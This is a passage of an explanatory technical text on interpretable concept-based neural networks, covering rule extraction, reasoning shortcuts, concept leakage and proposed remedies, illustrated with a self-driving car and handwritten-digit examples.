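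2. **Make the concepts compete.** Each concept gets a share αⱼ = exp(γⱼ/τ) / Σₗ exp(γₗ/τ), where the "temperature" τ sets how sharply large weights win. With τ = 1, the shares are 0.499, 0.499 and 0.002. The method divides them by the largest share, giving 1, 1 and 0.004, and multiplies each concept score by the result. Green light now has almost no influence.
3. **Reward short lists.** Training adds a penalty proportional to the entropy, −Σⱼ αⱼ log αⱼ, which is zero if one concept has the whole share and highest if all are equal. Here it is 0.71, compared with 1.10 for three equal shares.
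4. **Read off a truth table.** The method drops concepts whose rescaled share is below 0.5 and rounds the remaining scores, and the head's output, to true or false. It then runs the examples through the head and records each combination that occurs. With neither a pedestrian nor a red light, the car's output is 0.05, so it goes. With either one it is 0.95, and with both it is above 0.99, so it stops.
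5. **Write the formula.** Each "stop" row becomes a list of conditions joined by "and", and the rows are joined by "or":

(pedestrian ∧ red light) ∨ (pedestrian ∧ ¬red light) ∨ (¬pedestrian ∧ red light)

The sign ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not". A standard algorithm simplifies the formula to pedestrian ∨ red light, which is the driving rule. With more concepts, the method starts with the rows that cover the most examples and adds more as long as the formula's accuracy on held-out data improves.

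Barbiero and colleagues tested this on four tasks: predicting survival in intensive care, recognising electoral democracies, telling odd from even handwritten digits, and identifying birds. Fidelity is the share of cases in which the formula gives the same answer as the network.

| Task | Logic explained network | Ordinary network | Decision tree | Fidelity of formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intensive care | 79.1% | 77.8% | 77.5% | 79.1% |
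| Democracies | 94.5% | 94.5% | 85.6% | 90.9% |
| Odd or even | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Birds | 93.0% | 93.1% | 81.6% | 99.9% |

These bird scores, including the ordinary network's, are far above those of Koh and colleagues, so they are useful only for comparing methods within this study. The researchers also put the trees at a disadvantage by limiting their height to keep the rules short.

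Barbiero and colleagues measured a formula's length by its number of terms and assumed a layperson can handle about nine at most. Their formulas were almost as accurate as the rules from decision trees and Bayesian rule lists, and far shorter.

A formula can also reveal that a network has learned a misleading pattern from its training data. *PyTorch, Explain!* (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2021), a paper on software for these networks, gives the example "snow ∧ tree ↔ wolf", which would show that the wolves in the training pictures mostly stood in snowy woods.

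The formulas can misrepresent the network's decisions because they round its scores. The network calculates with graded scores, but the formula treats a picture with scores of 0.1 and 0.7 exactly like one with 0.2 and 0.9. In intensive care, the formula gave a different answer from the network in about one case in five. The formulas also varied between training runs. On a measure of how often the same concepts reappeared across five runs, the method scored 100% for digits but only 36% for birds and 29% for intensive care.

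### A new rule for each input

The Deep Concept Reasoner (Barbiero, Ciravegna and colleagues, 2023, *Interpretable Neural-Symbolic Concept Reasoning*) avoids the rounding problem by using its rule to make the decision. It represents each concept with both a truth degree between 0 and 1 and an embedding, which is a list of numbers that can hold more detail but that people can't read.

For each possible label, two small networks read the embeddings and write a rule. The relevance network decides whether a concept belongs in the rule, and the role network decides whether it appears as it is or with a "not". The system then applies the rule to the truth degrees:

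ŷ = minᵢ max(1 − rᵢ, ℓᵢ)

Here rᵢ is the relevance of concept i, and ℓᵢ is the truth of the concept or of its negation, depending on its role. An irrelevant concept has rᵢ = 0, so its term equals 1 and can't lower the minimum.

The paper's example is a soft yellow banana, with truth degrees of 1 for soft, 0 for round and 1 for yellow. The relevance network drops "soft", and the role network negates "round". The rule is therefore "banana if yellow and not round". Both conditions have truth 1, so the answer is "banana".

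Each rule can combine concepts using only "and" and "not". A car built this way might use "stop if red light" for one picture and "stop if pedestrian" for another. Joining the rules from all the training pictures with "or" would give the full driving rule.

The Deep Concept Reasoner was 97.4% accurate at adding two handwritten digits without being given the rules of addition. Four systems that were given the rules scored between 97.2% and 98.0%. The Deep Concept Reasoner also recovered the correct rules on two artificial tasks, and it beat other interpretable models by up to 25% on a standard measure of classification quality.

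Its largest gains came on tasks where the embeddings held more information than the truth degrees. The final step uses only the truth degrees, so the extra information must have affected the decision through the choice of rule. This is a real weakness in the explanation, which faithfully records the last step but not why the system chose that rule. With a pedestrian score of 1, for example, the car would stop under the rule "stop if pedestrian" but keep going under "stop if not pedestrian".

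The researchers acknowledge that the combined formula may not match the model's exact reasoning, and that rules can become long when two labels differ in many concepts. According to *CLMN* (2025), which uses similar rules for text, a classifier based only on the rules performs badly because it doesn't make full use of the underlying features.

### Concepts that other models supply

Annotating every training picture with every concept is expensive, and many tasks have no such annotations, so since about 2023 researchers have used other AI models to supply them. A language model lists concepts that might help distinguish the labels. A vision-language model, which can compare pictures with text, then estimates how well each concept fits each picture.

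*If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (Debole, Passerini and colleagues, 2025) compares three ways of labelling concepts by machine. LaBo passes the similarity scores between pictures and concepts straight to the head. Label-free concept bottleneck models train a detector to reproduce those scores. VLG-CBM uses a vision-language model to mark where each concept appears, then trains the detector on those marks. All three were given the experts' own list of concepts, so that any difference would come from the labelling rather than the choice of concepts. On some tasks the machine's labels still differed markedly from the experts'. Models could also classify pictures correctly from poor concepts, so good accuracy was not a reliable sign of good concepts.

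According to *Chat-CBM* (2025), models without human concept labels often use hundreds or thousands of concepts, which makes correcting them by hand nearly impractical. *AnyBottle* (2026) produces shorter lists, but an automated agent chooses the names, and the paper recommends that people review them before using the model for important decisions. *Caption Bottleneck Models* (2026) replaces the list with a written description of the picture, which it passes to the classifier.

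Tapli and colleagues found a more basic fault in several popular designs, which can classify pictures accurately even when the concepts are unrelated to them. They replaced the concepts with random strings such as "hboxpfschan", and then with terms from Roman law. The models still classified more than 85% of the pictures in the 100-category task correctly.

This happens because consecutive matrix multiplications can be combined into one. If the detector multiplies the image network's output by a matrix W_c, and the head multiplies the result by W_f, the two steps are equivalent to multiplying once by W_f W_c. Given enough concepts, training can make that product almost any matrix, whatever the concepts are called, so the model is then a linear probe with named intermediate values.

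Tapli and colleagues propose three remedies:

- **A non-linear detector.** Setting negative values to zero between two layers of the detector stops the matrices from merging. With this change, replacing relevant concepts with random ones cost about 25 percentage points.
- **A check before training.** A vision-language model scores the concepts for each picture, and the entropy of the 100 highest scores shows how selective they are. The maximum is ln 100, or about 4.61. On the 100-category task, relevant concepts averaged 3.66, Roman law 4.50 and random strings 4.57. The gap was much smaller for birds, at 4.31 for the real attributes and 4.49 for Roman law.
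- **A teacher.** The non-linear detector lowers accuracy, so the head also learns to imitate a linear probe. This raised accuracy from 82.3% to 85.5%, against the probe's 91.3%.

The first remedy clearly helps, but a model's accuracy still doesn't show whether its concepts are meaningful. With nonsense concepts, accuracy falls 25 points from 85.5% to about 60%, which is still far above the 1% expected from guessing. Tapli and colleagues say that models trained with a teacher need further checks for leakage.

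### One mistake, traced and corrected

Suppose the car with the small logical head reaches a crossing at dusk. The light is green, but a man in a dark coat is walking across. The detector outputs 0.1 for pedestrian, 0.05 for red light and 0.9 for green light. Apart from a tiny contribution from green light, the head calculates 6 × 0.1 + 6 × 0.05 − 3 = −2.1, which becomes a value of 0.11 for "stop". The car drives on until its safety driver brakes.

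Afterwards, an engineer reads in the trace that the car kept going because the detector found no pedestrian and no red light. She sees a pedestrian in the recording, so she sets pedestrian to 1 and runs the head again. The sum is now 3.3 and the value for "stop" is 0.96. The head would have stopped the car if it had received the right score, so the error was in the detector. She can add the picture with the corrected label to the training data, along with others taken at dusk.

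If the readings are treated as independent probabilities, the driving rule gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.95 = 0.145, not 0.11. Marra and colleagues point out that keeping a network's outputs between 0 and 1 doesn't make it combine them as probabilities. The difference is harmless here, but it could matter close to the threshold. An engineer who wants the head to compute the rule's probability has to build that calculation into it.

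The trace has the limit that Marra and colleagues describe. It is faithful to the symbolic step but doesn't explain why the detector gave the man a score of only 0.1. The detector may have missed the man because of his coat, the failing light or his position in the picture, or because its "pedestrian" unit had learned something other than pedestrians. To find out, the engineer has to examine the detector itself, for example by tracing the circuits that compute the score.

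## Can a network be right while its symbols mean the wrong things?

After the car drove on at dusk, the engineer had to consider that its "pedestrian" unit might respond to something other than pedestrians. Concept labels make that less likely, but they are expensive, and many neurosymbolic systems are trained without them. Instead, their builders supply the rule and the correct final answers, and training adjusts the detector until the rule produces those answers, regardless of what the units are named.

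Stevan Harnad described the general difficulty, the symbol grounding problem, in 1990. Marconato and colleagues review one form of it in neurosymbolic systems, called a reasoning shortcut. A system takes a reasoning shortcut when it predicts the right labels, in line with its rules, by giving its concepts the wrong meanings. Shortcuts can remain even if the rules are correct and complete and the training pictures cover every possible situation with no labelling mistakes.

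### The right stop with the wrong reason

The driving rule requires a stop for either a pedestrian or a red light, so a detector can send both to the "red light" unit and never use the "pedestrian" unit.

| On the road | Intended readings | Shortcut readings | Answer in both cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | none | none | go |
| Red light only | red light | red light | stop |
| Pedestrian only | pedestrian | red light | stop |
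| Both | pedestrian, red light | red light | stop |

Both detectors have zero training error, so nothing in training favours the intended one. A car can therefore stop for a pedestrian but report a red light, and checking the computation alone won't reveal the mistake.

The shortcut is harmless if the car only needs to stop at the right times, but it can cause harm when people reuse the concepts for another task. Marconato and colleagues imagine putting the same detector into an ambulance, with a new rule that lets it pass red lights in an emergency as long as no pedestrian is on the road. In their example, the detector reports a woman on the crossing as a red light and no pedestrian, so the ambulance drives toward her.

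Other kinds of reuse fail too. If engineers later train the car to recognise stop signs, it may learn to treat them as red lights as well. They might also prove mathematically that the car never moves while its "pedestrian" unit is active, but the proof would be worthless because the unit is never active in this car.

*Differentiable Logic Programming to Mitigate Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Systems* (2026) describes a related failure in which the network avoids one concept rather than confusing two. Suppose the main training signal is a rule of the form "if P, then Q", such as "if there is an ambulance, there is a siren". A network that always predicts that P is false satisfies the rule without having to learn Q.

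### Counting the wrong meanings

A simple arithmetic task lets us list every shortcut. Suppose a network is given pictures of two handwritten digits, each from 0 to 3, and the only label is their sum. The same detector reads each picture separately, and a fixed rule adds the two readings. The training set contains only two kinds of pair, (0, 1) with the label 1 and (2, 3) with the label 5.

With values from 0 to 3, the only way to get a sum of 1 is 0 + 1, in either order, and the only way to get 5 is 2 + 3. The detector can therefore read the four digits in four ways:

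| 0, 1, 2, 3 read as | Sum for (0, 1) | Sum for (2, 3) | Sum for (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| 1, 0, 2, 3 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 1, 0, 3, 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |

All four readings fit the training data, but three are wrong. Adding the pair (0, 2) with the label 2 leaves only the intended reading. Adding (0, 3) with the label 3 instead would also have left the reading in the last row, because 1 + 2 is also 3.

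In general, let g stand for the true concepts in an input and β\* for the rule that turns concepts into a label. Let α be the remapping, which gives the concepts the network reports when the true ones are g. The intended remapping is the identity, α(g) = g. A reasoning shortcut is any other remapping that the network can learn and that satisfies

β\*(α(g)) = β\*(g) for every g in the training data.

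In words, the rule gives the same label for the reported concepts as for the true ones. The number of shortcuts is the number of remappings that pass this test, minus one for the identity. This counts only deterministic shortcuts, in which each combination of true concepts always produces the same reported concepts. A network can also learn a mixture of several shortcuts.

The number of shortcuts grows very quickly. If M combinations of concepts share a label, a detector with no restrictions can map each one to any of the M, which gives M^M possibilities. The car has one combination for "go" and three for "stop", so 1 × 3³ = 27 remappings always yield the right answer, and 26 of them are shortcuts. Adding a green-light unit that the rule ignores doubles the combinations to two for "go" and six for "stop", which gives 2² × 6⁶ − 1 = 186,623 shortcuts.

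### What makes shortcuts possible

Marconato and colleagues identify four factors in the formula that together determine the count: the rule, the training data, the training objective and the range of detectors the network can learn.

The rule matters because the label reveals more about the concepts under some rules than under others. Take two yes-or-no concepts, C₁ and C₂. If the label is 2C₁ + C₂, each of the four combinations has its own label, so no shortcut is possible. If the label is "C₁ or C₂", three combinations share a label, and the network can confuse them and still get the label right. The data matters, as the pair (0, 2) showed. The objective matters because engineers can require more than correct labels, for instance that the network also redraw the picture from its concepts.

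The range of detectors the network can learn often has the largest effect on how many shortcuts exist. Suppose the task is to say whether two handwritten bits differ. A detector that looks at both bits at once has 15 possible shortcuts. If it has to read each bit separately and in the same way, the only shortcut left is to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) gives an extreme example in which a detector that sees both pictures together can report (8, 2) for every pair that sums to 10, without learning to read digits.

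More data of the same kind doesn't solve the problem. Marconato and colleagues summarise a 2024 proof of this by Yang and colleagues, which uses a quantity called knowledge complexity. This is the number of concept combinations that the rule excludes for each label, averaged over the labels in the data. In the car example with two concepts, "go" excludes three of the four combinations and "stop" excludes one, so if half the pictures are stops, the average is 2. The maximum is 3, reached when every label fits exactly one combination. Whenever the average is below the maximum and the choice of detector is unrestricted, some detector predicts every label perfectly while its error on the concepts is arbitrarily large.

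If a task has no deterministic shortcuts and a network's rule layer satisfies a condition called extremality, then a network that fits the labels perfectly must have learned the intended concepts. Extremality means, roughly, that splitting the probability between two combinations with different labels never makes the system more confident in a label than settling on one of them would. Systems that calculate with probabilities meet this condition, so for them, removing the deterministic shortcuts also removes every mixture.

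This theorem assumes unlimited data and a perfect fit. In 2023, Wang, Tsamoura and Roth proved a result for a finite number of examples, where each input has k parts and the same detector reads each part separately. They require that k copies of one concept always have a different label from k copies of another. Addition meets this requirement, since two 2s make 4 and two 3s make 6. Checking whether two bits differ does not, because (0, 0) and (1, 1) have the same label.

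When the requirement holds, the concept error is at most on the order of the k-th root of the label error. The root arises because a misreading may affect the label only if it happens in all k copies at once. With two digits, a label error of 1% could therefore accompany a concept error of around 10%, up to a constant factor. The argument also depends on identical digits appearing together. They do when a training set pairs digits at random, but the set with only (0, 1) and (2, 3) had no such pairs and allowed three shortcuts.

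### Symmetries of the rules

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026), in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, look for shortcuts in the rules, treating each known answer as a constraint on what the pictures can mean. They use the digits 0 to 3 again, but with the pairs (0, 3) and (1, 2), which both sum to 3. Even if each digit must have a different value, eight assignments fit, because swapping the readings within either pair or exchanging the two pairs leaves both sums at 3.

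These alternatives come from symmetries, which are relabellings that turn every valid assignment into another valid one. One check is to swap two values and see whether the constraints still hold. Takemura and colleagues prove that every swap breaks the constraints if a task has no shortcuts, but that a task can have shortcuts even when every swap breaks them. Their example has three pictures whose values must each be one higher than the last, with 0 following 2. The valid readings are (0, 1, 2), (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1). No swap of two values turns one of these into another, but moving every value up by one does.

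The number of labels needed to fix the meanings depends on the kind of symmetry. In the counterexample, labeling one picture settles the other two. The eight assignments need two labels, because each pair stays ambiguous until someone labels one of its pictures or otherwise rules out the alternatives. More generally, if there are r possible values and n valid assignments, each label can divide the assignments into at most r groups, so fixing the meanings takes at least log_r n labels. Here log₄ 8 = 1.5, so at least two are needed.

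Deciding whether a set of rules has shortcuts is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. On eight benchmark tasks, however, Takemura and colleagues' program took less than a second each time. All eight had shortcuts if several outputs could share a meaning, and six still did if every output needed its own. In four arithmetic tasks, fixing the meanings of only one or two outputs removed the shortcuts. BDD-OIA, the driving dataset behind the car example, required fixing the meanings of all 21 outputs, so the rules did not reduce the labelling needed. None of the team's methods worked on a synthetic version of the driving task. The driving counts are upper bounds because the program used only a few invented examples of each rule, but they suggest that we can infer little about driving tasks from results on digit arithmetic.

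The theory also leaves out a common case. It requires every output to have a different meaning, but trained networks often merge several concepts into one.

Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, found a further problem with the definition, which applies one relabelling to every position. That makes sense for digits but not for a benchmark such as CLE4EVR, where the positions hold colours, shapes, materials and sizes. Padding the lists of values to equal length makes the definition usable, but symmetries then appear to leave 90.91% of the pairs of solutions unexplained, and the details change with the order of attributes in a settings file. When Xu let each position have its own relabelling, the figure was 0%.

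Xu also trained networks on arithmetic with handwritten digits and found 94 shortcuts, cases where the answer was right but the digits were wrong. In all of them, the answer was a product of zero. Misreading the 3 in 0 × 3 as a 7, for example, doesn't change the product. When Xu altered the rule so that 7 played the part of zero, every shortcut moved to 7. The theory had also marked twelve other answers as ambiguous, but no shortcuts occurred there. Random misreadings alone would have produced about 6.2 shortcuts per training run, but 9.4 occurred. So the rule explains where the shortcuts occurred, and training apparently added to their number.

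### How to find a shortcut

Engineers can't detect a shortcut from accuracy on the final labels, but they can check whether the task allows one before training a network. A tool called countrss turns the rule and the known combinations of concepts into a logical formula whose solutions correspond to remappings, and estimates how many there are. A high count suggests that the task is prone to shortcuts, but engineers can't tell from it which remapping a particular network will learn.

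After training, the best check is to compare the network's concepts with human labels on some test pictures. Concept collapse, one useful summary, measures how far the network merges different concepts into one. The shortcut car, for example, has collapsed "pedestrian" into "red light". A network that only swaps 0 and 1 has zero collapse, so this measure would not detect the swap.

Without concept labels, engineers can train several networks on the same task and check whether they output the same concepts. Disagreement between accurate networks is a sign of shortcuts. Agreement is weaker evidence that there are none, because the networks may all have learned the same wrong meaning.

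### Remedies and their price

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts. In the worst case, this requires labels for every combination of concepts, because a flexible detector could fit the labelled combinations and misread the rest. The 20 yes-or-no concepts in BDD-OIA's rules have more than a million combinations. A detector that reads each object separately needs far fewer labels, because a label for one 4 then applies to every pair of digits that contains a 4. In a street scene, someone or something must first find the objects.

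Training on several tasks that share concepts also narrows down what the symbols can mean, but it needs another label for each training example, and the tasks must complement each other. In the example with (0, 1) and (2, 3), suppose a second label records whether the first digit is larger. This rules out all three shortcuts, since each reverses the order of at least one pair. Labeling the product instead would rule out none of them, because swapping two digits changes neither their sum nor their product.

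For a similar training set with the pairs (4, 5) and (3, 2), Marconato and colleagues recommend combining sums and products, and write that this leaves only the intended reading. The combination does rule out reading 4 and 5 as 3 and 6, but the network could still read 4 as 5 and 5 as 4.

Some remedies need no labels. Reconstruction adds a second network that has to redraw the picture from the concepts, which is difficult if a 3 and a 5 have both become "4". It can't prevent the first network from consistently swapping two concepts, because the second network can learn to draw a 0 whenever it receives "1". It also adds computation, and redrawing a whole street from a few concepts is hardly practical. Entropy maximisation rewards the network for using all its concepts about equally often over a batch of examples. It takes little computation, but it doesn't guarantee that the concepts have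 the right meanings.

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, compared such remedies with their own, which uses prototypes. It works as follows.

1. People label a few example pictures for each concept, possibly just one.
2. The network turns each picture into a list of numbers, z. The prototype of a concept, p_c, is the average of the lists for its labelled pictures.
3. For a new picture, the probability of concept c is exp(−‖z − p_c‖²) / Σ_d exp(−‖z − p_d‖²), where the sum runs over all the competing concepts. The nearer the picture is to a prototype, the more probable that concept becomes.
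4. Training adjusts the network so that the rule gives the right answers. Because the concepts depend on distances to the prototypes, a picture's resemblance to the labelled examples affects every adjustment.

They tested this on sums of two handwritten digits, with only some of the possible pairs in the training set. The table gives F1 scores for the digits. An F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and is lowered by both missed cases and false alarms. DeepProbLog adds up the probabilities of all the concept combinations that lead to an answer, and Logic Tensor Networks calculate with degrees of truth. The third system uses the semantic loss, the penalty for readings that don't fit the rule.

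| Remedy | Concept labels | DeepProbLog | Semantic loss | Logic Tensor Networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Reconstruction | None | 0.07 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Entropy | None | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.55 |
| Some concept labels | Every 4 and 9 | 0.01 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Labels and entropy | Every 4 and 9 | 0.96 | 0.31 | 0.98 |
| All of these together | Every 4 and 9 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.95 |
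| Prototypes | One picture per digit | 0.96 | 0.98 | 0.95 |

Ten labelled pictures worked at least as well as thousands of labels for two digits. The labels alone don't explain this, because an ordinary DeepProbLog detector reached only 0.55 when Andolfi and Giunchiglia trained it on the same ten pictures, plus more than 150 altered copies, before the main training.

Prototypes work only if pictures of the same concept form a cluster, as pictures of handwritten digits readily do. They also work much better when every concept has an example. In a task with coloured shapes, DeepProbLog scored 0.94 with examples of every concept, 0.65 with one concept missing and 0.42 with two missing.

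Driving was far harder. Andolfi and Giunchiglia labelled 126 pictures from BDD-OIA for 21 yes-or-no concepts each, and the concept score rose from 0.08 to 0.16. Both figures varied by about 0.13 to 0.15 between runs, so the rise may not mean much. The fall in collapse from 0.82 to 0.35 is better evidence that the prototypes helped, but most of the concepts were still wrong. None of the remedies that Marconato and colleagues compared has yet removed all the shortcuts from this task.

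### Signalling doubt

If engineers can't remove a shortcut, they can at least build a system that assigns low confidence to the concepts the shortcut affects. *A homotopy-type-theoretic generalization of neurosymbolic inference* (2026) describes the ideal as spreading probability evenly over all the concept combinations that fit the data equally well. Ordinary systems tend to assign high probability to one combination without evidence favoring it over the others.

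A method called bears trains several detectors and rewards them for finding different solutions. One may classify the woman on the crossing as a pedestrian and another as a red light. Their average is then 0.5 for each concept, so the user can see that neither label should be trusted, while the detectors still agree about green lights. The car's decisions don't suffer, because it stops whichever detector it uses. According to Marconato and colleagues, 5 to 10 detectors are enough in practice. The method needs no concept labels, but training several detectors takes more compute than training one.

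A single detector of the usual kind can't express this uncertainty. Most systems treat their concepts as independent given the picture, because this makes the calculation faster. If such a detector assigns 0.5 to "pedestrian" and 0.5 to "red light", it also assigns 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to there being neither, and therefore to driving on. To express that one or the other is present without specifying which, the detector has to represent how the concepts depend on each other. NeSyDM, by van Krieken and colleagues, does this with a diffusion model, which starts with every concept hidden and fills them in step by step. It needs only one model, and its uncertainty estimates were at least as good as those of bears.

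Uncertainty about the concepts can show people where labels would be most useful, though it doesn't correct the concepts. In experiments that Marconato and colleagues describe, asking for labels where bears was least certain reduced shortcuts with fewer labels than asking where an ordinary system was least certain.

### When the network learns the rules as well

So far the rule has been fixed and correct. A concept bottleneck model usually learns its rule for combining concepts (its head) from data, so both the concepts and the rule can be wrong. Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues (2025) call this a joint reasoning shortcut in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens*.

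Some departures from the intended concepts don't count as joint shortcuts. If the network swaps "pedestrian" and "red light" everywhere and its rule accounts for the swap, the system is as good as the intended one, and people only need to rename the units. Bortolotti and colleagues therefore accept any reordering or reversible relabelling of the concepts that the learned rule undoes. They prove that, under the same extremality condition as before, a task with no deterministic joint shortcuts has no joint shortcuts at all. But such tasks are rarer than tasks that have no shortcuts when the rule is given. In a small version of a task where the network has to say whether the sum of two digits is odd, they count 64 shortcuts with the rule given and about 100,000 joint shortcuts with the rule learned.

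Suppose the training set for this task contains only pairs of two even digits, two odd digits, or an odd digit followed by an even one. A network could reduce each digit to 0 if it is even and 1 if it is odd, then subtract the second value from the first. The result is 0 for the first two kinds of pair and 1 for the third, so every training answer is correct. But an even digit followed by an odd one gives −1, which isn't a valid answer. The network has learned simpler concepts and a simpler rule than the intended ones, and both work only on the kinds of pair in the training set.

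Bortolotti and colleagues trained a concept bottleneck model on exactly these pairs and tested it on the missing kind. They also tried two kinds of extra supervision: labels for the digits, and examples that trained the head to match the true digits to the right answer. The table gives F1 scores for the final answer.

| Help during training | Familiar kinds of pair | Missing kind |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.01 |
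| Examples of the rule | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| Concept labels | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| Both | 0.97 | 0.97 |

Examples of the rule did not help on their own, because a correct head still gets the wrong inputs from a detector that has learned the wrong concepts. Concept labels alone were not enough either. The training data never showed an even digit before an odd one, so the head was not trained to combine them correctly.

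Joint shortcuts were common on the full version of the task too. The concept bottleneck model scored 0.90 on the answers but only 0.09 on the digits, and the rule it learned was about as good as guessing. DeepProbLog received the correct rule and still scored only 0.43 on the digits. On plain addition, which has no joint shortcuts when all the pairs are present, the concept bottleneck model scored 0.98 on the answers and 0.99 on the digits, as the theorem predicts.

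Among the remedies that use no labels, reconstruction and entropy maximisation improved neither the concepts nor the rule here. Contrastive learning, which also uses no labels, trains a network to give the same concepts for slightly altered copies of a picture and different ones for different pictures. This kept the digits from merging but didn't give them the right meanings.

Concept bottleneck models with full concept labels are less likely to learn symbols with the wrong meanings, because the labels fix what the units mean. Their heads can still learn the wrong rule when two concepts nearly always occur together. If almost every pedestrian in the training pictures is on a marked crossing, the head may learn to stop for the crossing and give little weight to the pedestrian. The car could then hit someone who steps into the road elsewhere, even though every symbol has the correct meaning.

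## Does a concept score carry more information than its name admits?

A unit that detects its concept perfectly can still mislead people, because its graded score can also encode other information. Suppose the car's only concepts are "pedestrian" and "red light", and in some training pictures a police officer waves traffic through a red light. The right answer for those pictures is "go", but neither concept covers the officer. Joint training, which adjusts the detector and the head together, can encode the officer's presence in the "red light" score, giving 0.62 for an ordinary red light and 0.58 when the officer is there. With nobody crossing, the head computes 100 × red light − 60 and squashes the result to between 0 and 1. The output for "stop" is then 0.88 for the ordinary red light and 0.12 when the officer is there.

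Both scores round to "present", so the car's concepts are all correct, and its driving is correct too. But an engineer who compares the two traces sees a red light in both and can't tell why the car stopped once and drove on once. If she changes the 0.58 to 1 because the light is plainly red, the car stops in front of the officer.

This is task leakage, or leakage from the answer, in which the score gives the head more information about the right answer than the true concept would. Leakage can also occur between concepts, for instance if the "red light" score rises slightly whenever there is a pedestrian. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, produced both kinds in a small experiment with two concepts and a task label that was true when either concept was, as in the driving rule. When they gave the concept labels very little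 weight in training, the first concept's scores were distributed more like the task label than like the concept.

### Where the extra information comes from

Joint training encourages leakage but isn't necessary for it. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) removed every 4 and 5 from a set of handwritten digits, then trained a detector for the concepts "is a 4" and "is a 5". The true value of both concepts was "no" for every remaining picture. They then froze the detector and trained a head to tell odd digits from even ones using the two scores. Its accuracy should have been 50%, but it was 69%.

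The detector was trained without the odd-or-even labels. But its score for "is a 4" depends on how far a picture lies from the boundary between 4s and other digits, so a 9 and a 0 can get different scores even though neither is a 4. The scores therefore describe roughly where each picture lies among the others, which is useful for many tasks.

An incomplete list of concepts makes the problem worse. In another test, the label depended on three independent concepts, but Mahinpei and colleagues gave the network only two of them. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, a classifier that received the true values of those two reached 0.875. The jointly trained concept model reached 0.999, so its two concept scores must have carried information about the third concept.

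In an example from Parisini and colleagues, a model scores concepts such as the tumour's grade from a local biopsy, then uses those scores to recommend cancer treatment. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which isn't one of the concepts, so during training the grade score may come to encode signs of spread as well.

### Measuring leakage

The two measures that Parisini and colleagues proposed compare the predicted concepts with the true ones. Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, write them as follows:

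task leakage of concept i = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y))

leakage between concepts i and j = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)] / √(H(ĉᵢ) H(ĉⱼ)))

Here cᵢ is the true concept, ĉᵢ is its score and y is the right answer. H is entropy, the uncertainty in bits about a quantity, and I is mutual information, how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another.

Take 100 pictures of the empty crossing: 50 with no red light, 40 with an ordinary red light and 10 with the officer. The car should stop in 40 of them, so H(y) is 0.97 bits. Knowing whether the light is red removes 0.61 bits of that uncertainty. The leaky score removes all 0.97, because it also separates the officer's pictures from the rest. Task leakage is therefore (0.97 − 0.61) / 0.97, or 0.37. *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) uses a related measure, the information the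 scores add about the answer once the true concepts are known. Here that is 0.36 bits.

A low leakage score doesn't show that the concepts produced the decision. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) applied both measures to four designs, and ECBM scored lowest by far, with 0.0017 for task leakage and zero for leakage between concepts. It scored low because it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, so training didn't push extra information into them.

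Another check measures how much of a model's accuracy a new classifier can recover from the displayed scores alone. Saralajew and colleagues did this for concept embedding models, which give the head a long list of numbers for each concept but show people a single score. With attributes labelled separately for each bird photograph, the model identified 67.5% of the species. A new classifier identified 52.2% from the displayed scores and 68.6% from the hidden lists. In a test with species-level labels, the researchers also blurred the part of the bird that a concept refers to. This changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases but lowered the concept's score by only 0.034 on average.

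### Swapping detectors and heads

If a detector and its head have developed a private code, the detector should work poorly with other heads. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez (2026), in *Assessing Reliability of Symbol Detection in Concept Bottleneck Models*, tested this by training five models separately on the same list of concepts and pairing each detector with the other models' heads.

On the bird photographs, with full concept labels, accuracy was 70.7% for the original pairs and 70.2% for the swapped ones. The researchers then used artificial pictures of coloured shapes, to be sorted into five classes, and gave the concept labels less weight in training. The remedy in the table is a training method described below.

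| Weight of concept labels | Original pairs | Swapped pairs | Concepts correct | Swapped pairs with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 98.5% | 100% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 26.1% | 56.6% | 50.5% |
| 0.01 | 99.6% | 20.5% | 51.6% | 29.5% |

Guessing among five classes gives 20% accuracy. So at the lowest weight, each model solved the task almost perfectly through symbols that were useless to the other heads. Results for individual swaps varied widely because two models occasionally learned similar codes by chance.

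The remedy trains one detector with five heads. Training zeroes a random fifth of the concept scores for each head at every step, which keeps the heads different and stops any of them from relying on a single score. A second phase penalises the heads for depending on concepts that the detector recognises poorly or that separately trained detectors disagree on. With a penalty weight of 0.1, the swapped accuracy nearly doubled, but at 0.01 the gain was small compared with the variation between swaps. On birds, the full remedy lowered ordinary accuracy by 1.5 points.

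Even at 0.1, where the heads became more interchangeable, the symbols matched their names only slightly better than before. The share of correct concepts rose only to 62.3%, and a detector that always answered "absent" would score 60%. This is because each picture has one of three shapes, one of three colours, one of two sizes and one of two positions, so six of the ten concepts are always absent.

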